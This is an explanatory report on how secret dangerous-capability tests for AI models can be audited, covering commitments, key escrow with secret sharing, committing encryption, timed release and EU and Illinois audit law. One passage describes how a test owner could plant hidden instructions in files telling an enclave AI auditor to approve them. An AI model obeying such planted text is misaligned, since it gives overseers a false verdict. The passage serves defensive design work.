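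A set of 200 moderately difficult questions about cooking could pass all five checks. A person or a program has to understand the questions to tell that they are about cooking and not weapons.

#### An AI auditor in the enclave

Rowstron (2026) argues in *Agentic Witnessing* that zero-knowledge proofs suit precise mathematical conditions but are a poor fit for questions of quality. In his design, a language model inside an enclave reads the private files and answers an outside party's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits of information, so with a limit of 40 questions, at most 80 bits can leave the enclave.

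Rowstron tried this on the code for 21 published computer-science papers. When he gave the system a randomly chosen wrong paper, it correctly reported every time that the code didn't implement that paper. It was less consistent on matters of judgement. Three of his questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, didn't depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them changed when he swapped the papers. Relevance is also a matter of judgement, so one verdict from an AI auditor would be weak evidence of it.

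The prototype also was not private enough for a hazardous test. Rowstron only simulated the enclave, and the auditor sent what it read to a commercial model outside the enclave. A smaller model could run entirely inside but would judge less well. Even 80 bits are a lot for a short test, since they can encode the answers to 40 four-option questions.

A dishonest owner could hide instructions to the AI auditor in the files, telling it to approve them. Rowstron accepts that he can't prevent this. His system fixes the files before the questions begin and keeps a signed record of everything the auditor reads, so the owner would leave evidence. That might deter a company that could face a lawsuit, but someone would first have to become suspicious and look for it.

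### Judging relevance

A dangerous-capability test is relevant if a model that does well on it could help someone cause the harm in question. That depends on facts that aren't in the test file, such as which steps most people fail at and what they could already find in a library. No one can compute these facts from the committed file, so experts in the field have to judge the test's relevance.

The experts also have to consider the set as a whole. Two hundred excellent questions about one step reveal little about a model's ability at the others, and a model that fails at another step may be no help to anyone. The experts can classify each opened item by the step it covers and by whether it asks the model to recall a fact or solve a problem. Each expert should do this separately, before knowing the model's score. The auditor should report how often they disagreed, because an average of their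 ratings would hide disagreement about whether an item matters.

Most readers will never see the hidden items, so they have to rely on a published description of the topics and difficulty. A useful description might state that 80 of a test's 200 items require planning, 70 require troubleshooting and 50 require recalling facts, that specialists average 70%, and that guessing scores 25%.

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues list what such a description should contain, based on the literature and interviews with more than 20 people who make, use or study benchmarks. It should define the capability, explain how the tasks reflect it, and state how people should and shouldn't interpret the score. It should also give the highest and lowest possible scores, along with the scores for humans and random guessing.

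A description like this reveals no items, and specialists who will never see the items can still object to it. They may notice that the test leaves out the hardest step, or that it consists mostly of textbook facts. With such a description, readers would have known whether Anthropic's 33 private questions on biological weapons required facts or reasoning. It also puts the author's claims on record before the score is known.

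A hidden test's author writes its description, and the test can be bad even if the description is true. FrontierMath's problems came from expert mathematicians and covered most of modern mathematics, yet 42% of them needed attention. Difficulty is especially misleading as a sign of quality, because a wrong answer key makes an item look hard. Many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 kept failing were hard only because the tests rejected correct fixes. Reuel and colleagues did not score criteria that outsiders would find difficult to assess, so a benchmark can do well on their checklist even if no one has judged whether its items are relevant.

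The description of a hazardous test may also be dangerous. A detailed list of topics would show which steps the experts consider important, much like the published questions in *Hashmarks*. The author may have to keep the categories as broad as "planning" and "troubleshooting", which would give a specialist little basis for judging relevance.

A published description is more useful as a claim for the auditor to test than as a substitute for reading the items. The author can include it in the manifest and label every item with its category. If 80 of the 200 items require planning, experts should find about 12 of them in a random sample of 30. The chance that they would find five or fewer is below 1%.

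## Revealing the test set to auditors under escrow

A random audit works only if somebody can still supply the items. By September the test author may have lost the file, gone out of business or changed her mind about showing it, and nobody can recover the file from the commitment C. In an escrow arrangement, third parties hold a copy, or the keys to one, and release it under conditions that everyone agreed to in advance.

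Unlike many secrets, a hazardous test set may never be safe to publish, so the parties can't simply agree on a date to release everything. A software flaw is of little use to attackers once most users have installed the patch, but nobody can patch a chemical reaction or a human cell. The danger from such items falls only if someone develops a defence, such as a vaccine, or if the same information becomes easy to find elsewhere. Either change might make ten of the 200 items harmless and leave the rest as dangerous as before. Publication is also irreversible, whereas an author who withholds safe items by mistake can still publish them later.

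### Separating the file from its key

The author can encrypt the test set and give the encrypted file and its key to different organisations:

```
K       = random 256-bit key
package = salt, manifest, items, answer key, item salts
E       = Encrypt(K, package)
```

She gives E to a custodian, such as a data archive, and K to one or more key holders, so neither side can read the test set without the other. She also publishes the digest of E beside C. Anyone can then ask the custodian to prove that it still has the right encrypted file, and the auditor can later check the decrypted contents against C. A second custodian in another building guards against losing the file in a fire.

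If the author has divided a large set into batches, she should encrypt each batch with its own key, so that auditing one doesn't expose the others.

### Who should hold the key

The simplest escrow agent is a single trusted organisation, such as a law firm. Everyone knows who holds the key and who is responsible if it leaks. But one theft, bribe or forgotten password can expose the key or make it inaccessible.

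A government AI safety institute may have secure rooms and staff cleared to handle dangerous material, but it may also have reasons to withhold the key. A government that relies on the developer's models could be reluctant to expose a bad test, and it could classify the items so that no outside auditor ever sees them. If the institute wrote the test, it would also control the evidence about its own work.

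The author can avoid relying on any single holder by splitting the key. *Shamir's secret sharing*, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, does this with a curve. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so if any three of five holders should be able to recover K, the author hides it in a parabola:

f(x) = K + ax + bx²

She chooses a and b at random and gives f(1) to holder 1, f(2) to holder 2, and so on. The key is f(0), which nobody receives. All the numbers are remainders after division by a prime. With the prime 23 and K = 7, a = 2 and b = 5, the five shares are 14, 8, 12, 3 and 4. Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the key like this:

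3 × 14 − 3 × 8 + 12 = 30, which leaves 7 when divided by 23

Other groups of three holders use different multipliers. Two holders together learn nothing about the key, because each of the 23 possible keys fits exactly one curve of this form through their two points. A real 256-bit key works the same way with a much larger prime.

#### The chance of losing the key

Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing its share. Recovery fails if three or more shares are lost:

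```
three lost:  10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2  = 0.113%
four lost:    5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95    = 0.003%
five lost:        0.05^5           = 0.00003%
total                              = 0.116%
```

That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single holder. The next table adds other arrangements. Its last column assumes each holder also has a 5% chance of letting its share leak.

| Arrangement | Nobody can recover the key | The key leaks |
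|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| Three holders, all needed | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three holders, any two needed | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Five holders, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

No organisation appears to have announced an escrow of this kind for a hazardous AI test set, so evidence about how well people look after their shares has to come from elsewhere. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of professional cryptographers, used the arrangement in the third row for its 2025 election. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement, which explains that all three trustees were required so that no two could collude to decrypt votes or determine the outcome. One trustee irretrievably lost his private key, and nobody could decrypt the result. *IACR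 Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier) recounts that the association had to nullify the election. Graham Turner reported that it then adopted a system that needs only two of the three trustees, and gave trustees clearer written procedures.

The figures in the table also depend on the holders failing independently. A 1% chance of a single event destroying every share, such as a fault in a storage service that all five use, would raise the risk in the last row from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The holders should therefore use different software and store their shares in different places.

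#### What three holders could do together

Any three holders who collude can rebuild K without the other two noticing. They still need E, so the custodian shouldn't hold a share and should record every request for a copy. If they get E, they can read all 200 items and sell or publish them, but they can't pass off an altered test as the original because it wouldn't match C.

Three of the five holders can also block an opening by destroying or withholding their shares, since the remaining two can't recover anything. A government with power over three holders could force an opening or block one. The author can prevent this by choosing no more than two holders from any one country.

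### Exposing a false share

Suppose holder 3 returns 13 instead of 12. The calculation above then gives 31, which leaves 8, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that this is the wrong key. The auditor finds out only when the decryption fails. With just three shares, she can't tell which one is false, or whether the holder changed it or the author handed out a bad share.

*Verifiable secret sharing* lets people check each share separately. In a well-known method by Paul Feldman, the author publishes a disguised version of each number in the formula. In our small example, she raises 2 to the powers 7, 2 and 5 and publishes the remainders after division by 47, which are 34, 4 and 32. Anyone can use these to work out what 2 raised to a holder's share should leave. For holder 2, the exponents are x = 2 and x² = 4:

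34 × 4^2 × 32^4 leaves 21 when divided by 47

Holder 2's real share is 8, and 2^8 = 256 also leaves a remainder of 21. If holder 2 claims the share is 9, the check fails, because 2^9 leaves 42. The check works because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, which here gives 7 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 4, or f(2).

Anyone could work back from 34 to the key because these numbers are so small. Doing the same with numbers hundreds of digits long means solving the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on today's computers.

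The holders should run this check in March, when they receive their shares, so that the author can correct a mistake before the test. The auditor runs it again when the holders return the shares. Shoup (2025) presents a scheme for *verifiably encrypting* the shares to a committee, which lets people check the shares while they are still encrypted. He describes it as extremely simple to implement, though not the most efficient method. It is aimed at committees of up to about 13 that only occasionally need new shares, for example when a holder leaves. Once the remaining holders have new shares, they must delete their old ones, since any three old shares still give the key.

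### One encrypted file that opens to two texts

Verified shares fix the key before the test. An author who keeps the key herself and releases it later, as in *First Proof*, may find it easier to cheat, because encryption doesn't always bind her to one text.

A toy cipher shows why. It numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, and each number in the key tells the reader how far to count back from a letter of the encrypted text, going round from A to Z if necessary. The encrypted text is NOON:

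| Key | Decrypted text |
|---|---|
| 9, 14, 22, 15 | EASY |
| 6, 14, 23, 10 | HARD |

An author could publish NOON in March and decide in September which key to release. The digest of NOON does not prevent this, because the encrypted text is the same whichever key the author releases.

Modern ciphers make this harder but don't always prevent it. AES-GCM, a very common cipher, stretches a short key into a long stream of random-looking bytes and combines it with the file. A cheat can't choose that stream freely, so most of the bytes that make sense under one key turn into noise under the other. But many file formats contain stretches that programs skip, so the cheat puts each file's content where the other has a skipped stretch. AES-GCM also adds a short tag that exposes tampering by anyone who doesn't know the key. The cheat knows both keys, so she can calculate one spare block that makes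 the same tag valid for both.

*Key commitment* means that an encrypted file decrypts to a valid text only with the key that produced it. *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment* explains that authenticated encryption generally doesn't guarantee this. The paper's tool builds AES-GCM files that open as either of two valid documents, depending on the key, in formats that include PDF, Windows programs and medical images. Facebook's system for reporting abusive messages had this weakness. It identified an attachment by a hash of the encrypted file, so a sender could make one file that opened as an abusive picture with one key and an innocent one with another. The recipient saw the abusive picture but could not properly report it.

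*Efficient Schemes for Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Hoang, 2022) modifies AES-GCM and a related method so that the encrypted file commits its author to the key, or to both the key and the message, without lengthening the file. A test author who uses ordinary encryption can get the same assurance from C, because C covers the text itself, and if E can be decrypted to two different packages, only one can match C.

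A commitment to the text is necessary even with better encryption, because the author might have encrypted the wrong file. Nobody would notice until a dispute, when it may be too late to get the right one. The parties should therefore have a program in an enclave decrypt E before the test, compare its contents with C, and publish only whether they match.

### When to release the items

The escrow agreement has to specify what triggers a release and who will see the test items. If only an auditor will see them, the items can be released while they are still dangerous.

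Releasing the items only in a dispute exposes them least, because nobody reads them if the author and the developer agree on the score. But if the developer wrote its own test, nobody else can start a dispute, however bad the test is. A developer might also raise disputes just to expose a test set it doesn't like, so the agreement should limit how many each side can raise.

A fixed date doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but it means that an auditor reads the items even when nobody doubts the score.

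A regulator may have good reason to demand the test items even when the author and the developer would both rather keep them sealed. The escrow agreement should name the regulators entitled to demand them, because otherwise any government could ask for a collection of questions about weapons.

The last possible trigger is that the danger has passed. Only this trigger could justify publishing the items, and it is the hardest to judge.

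In August 2026, someone who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center proposed a trigger of this kind for AI models. The proposal would give each released version of a model its own hash, record the safety tests in an enclave, and put an identical copy of the model in escrow. The copy would become public on a schedule fixed in advance, for example when public models were already stronger on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the copy against the hash and the test records.

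This makes sense for a model, because someone who wants help with a weapon gains little from an old model when a stronger one is freely available. It works less well for test items. Suppose our model scored 62% on the 200 items, and a public model later scores 70%. The public model still fails 60 items, and publishing the answer key would reveal those answers. For the 140 it solves, the key would also add an expert's confirmation that the answer is right. The questions themselves may become more dangerous as public models get stronger, since more people could follow up the hints in them.

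The trigger works better for items that are secret only to prevent contamination. For hazardous items, specialists would have to decide case by case whether ordinary sources already contain the answer or a defence has made it useless.

A sensible agreement would have the escrow agent send the items to an auditor on a fixed date, or earlier if a dispute arises or a named regulator asks. Publishing the items later should require a new decision.

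### Release that nobody can stop

An author can also arrange for a file to open after a certain time without anyone's permission. Timothy May first described the idea, and in 1996 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the first solution, called a *time-lock puzzle*. The key to the file depends on the result of a long calculation whose steps must be done one after another. The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time.

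With n = 253 and t = 10, the results are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. A thousand computers can't find the 71 any faster than one, because each step needs the result of the previous step. The author can take a shortcut because she knows that 253 is 11 × 23. The factors tell her that the powers of 2 repeat each time the exponent grows by 220, so she can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with 144. For a real puzzle, n is hundreds of digits long and nobody else can find its factors.

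The waiting time depends on the solver's hardware. If the fastest machine today computes ten million squarings a second, a one-year puzzle needs about 316 trillion squarings. A machine ten times faster would finish in five weeks. The puzzle also opens first for whoever has the best hardware and starts earliest, which could be a hostile government, and the author wouldn't know.

In *threshold time-release*, a group of servers replaces the calculation. Each server holds a share of a master key, and at each scheduled time, enough of them work together to publish the key for that time. The author encrypts her file so that the key for noon on 1 March 2036 will open it. The date is precise, and she doesn't have to rely on any single server. But if enough servers collude, they can open the file early, and if too many shut down, nobody can open it.

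Once such a file is public, the author can't cancel the release, because people may already have downloaded copies. This is useful for material like the *First Proof* answers, which an author might be tempted to delay releasing. For a hazardous test, however, the author would have to decide in 2026 that the items will be safe in 2036. A custodian who held the encrypted file could stop the release, but the author would then be relying on the custodian again. Timed release is better suited to the harmless parts of a sealed test, such as the danger threshold and the scoring rules.

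### From receipt to report

The auditor's work depends on her level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks to a few months testing a system through its API and see a limited amount of non-public information. A more extensive audit takes months and includes staff interviews and internal documents such as unredacted safety cases (a developer's full arguments that a model is safe). Comparing digests would fit the shorter audit, but judging hazardous items needs specialists and more time.

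For our example, the procedure would be:

1. The auditor records which trigger applies. She gets C, the digest of E and the timestamps from the public log, because the author could give her false ones.
2. She receives E from the custodian and checks its digest.
3. On a computer with no network connection, she verifies the holders' shares, combines three of them and decrypts E.
4. She recomputes C from the salt and the manifest, checks every file against the manifest and counts the items.
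5. She confirms that the signed record of the run on 10 March contains the same C.
6. She marks the model's saved answers by the committed rules and compares her total with the published 124.
7. Specialists review a random sample of the items.
8. She destroys the key and the decrypted files. The author encrypts the items again with a new key and new shares, and the custodian deletes the old E.

Step 8 can't protect against someone who has secretly kept both the old key and the old file, so the agreement should require a witness at step 3.

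The public report should include C, the dates, the trigger, the result of each check, the recalculated score and the number of faulty items in the sample. It should also identify the auditor and who paid her, and list any steps she could not carry out. It must leave out the test items, and also the salt, because anyone with the salt could confirm that a leaked copy is genuine.

### When a check fails

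If the digest doesn't match, the auditor should first look for a harmless explanation, such as a re-saved file or the wrong version. The agreement might give the author 14 days to supply the original bytes. If these don't match either, the report should state that the file does not open C and that nobody has verified the test set behind the score of 124. If the manifest matches and only one file fails, the report should name that file. It shouldn't accuse the author of fraud on this evidence alone, or print an unsalted digest of the file she supplied.

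If the holders have lost three shares, E is useless, but the author may still have her own copy. The auditor can accept that copy if it opens C, because the commitment doesn't depend on where the file comes from. The report should then state that the escrow failed but the test set matched. If nobody has a copy, the headline set is missing and there is no score, as with any missed reveal.

If a key holder refuses, the report should name the holder and give its reason. The audit can continue with any three of the others, and if a custodian refuses, the second custodian can supply E. Refusals could be more common than losses. If each key holder has a 20% chance of losing or withholding its share, recovery fails 5.8% of the time. A holder may honestly believe that the trigger hasn't occurred, so the agreement should name an arbitrator who can decide within days.

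### Whether the law reaches withheld items

In the European Union, the answer depends on who has the items. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for its documentation or any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. This seems broad enough to include test items that the developer wrote or kept, if the Commission needs them for that assessment. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers face fines if they don't respond or supply incomplete or misleading information. These powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026.

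The article applies only to the provider, so it doesn't compel an outside test author or a key holder. The developer may also have nothing to hand over. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes outside testing in which the developer neither logs nor keeps the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs, though evaluators share some of them by agreement. This protects a secret test from the developer, but it also prevents the regulator from obtaining the items.

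Developers that signed the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for general-purpose AI (GPAI), have promised to show a little more. They give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a sufficiently large number if the AI Office asks for more. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Five items are 2.5% of our test, and if 10% of the items were faulty, a random sample of five would include a faulty one only 41% of the time. The samples also don't have to include the answer key.

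The Commission can run its own tests as well. The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out its power to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other means, including source code. More detailed rules followed in July, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Two of them matter for secret tests:

- The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, which helps keep its questions secret.
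- The Commission treats a document as not received if it is unusable. A provider that sent the encrypted file without the key would probably not have answered the request, although the regulation doesn't mention encryption.

An outside author should read the rules on access to the file before she volunteers her items, because by supplying them she agrees to that access. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see all the documents in full, under terms that forbid them to pass anything on to the developer. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm to whoever submitted it outweighs its importance to the developer's defence.

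Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" to check whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section covers how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could argue that she needs the test items. The Act doesn't mention test items, and a developer could reply that the auditor can check the procedure without reading the questions.

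The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. She can still check the hash by bringing C with her and leaving with only the result. She should insist on using her own computer, because a program on the developer's machine could be written to display any digest.

The state sees less than the auditor, because the developer sends the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy of the audit report. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

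Like the EU's Article 91, the Illinois audit duty binds the developer and not an independent test author. A regulator that wants to be sure of access to the author's test items can ask to be named in the escrow agreement before the author makes the commitment.
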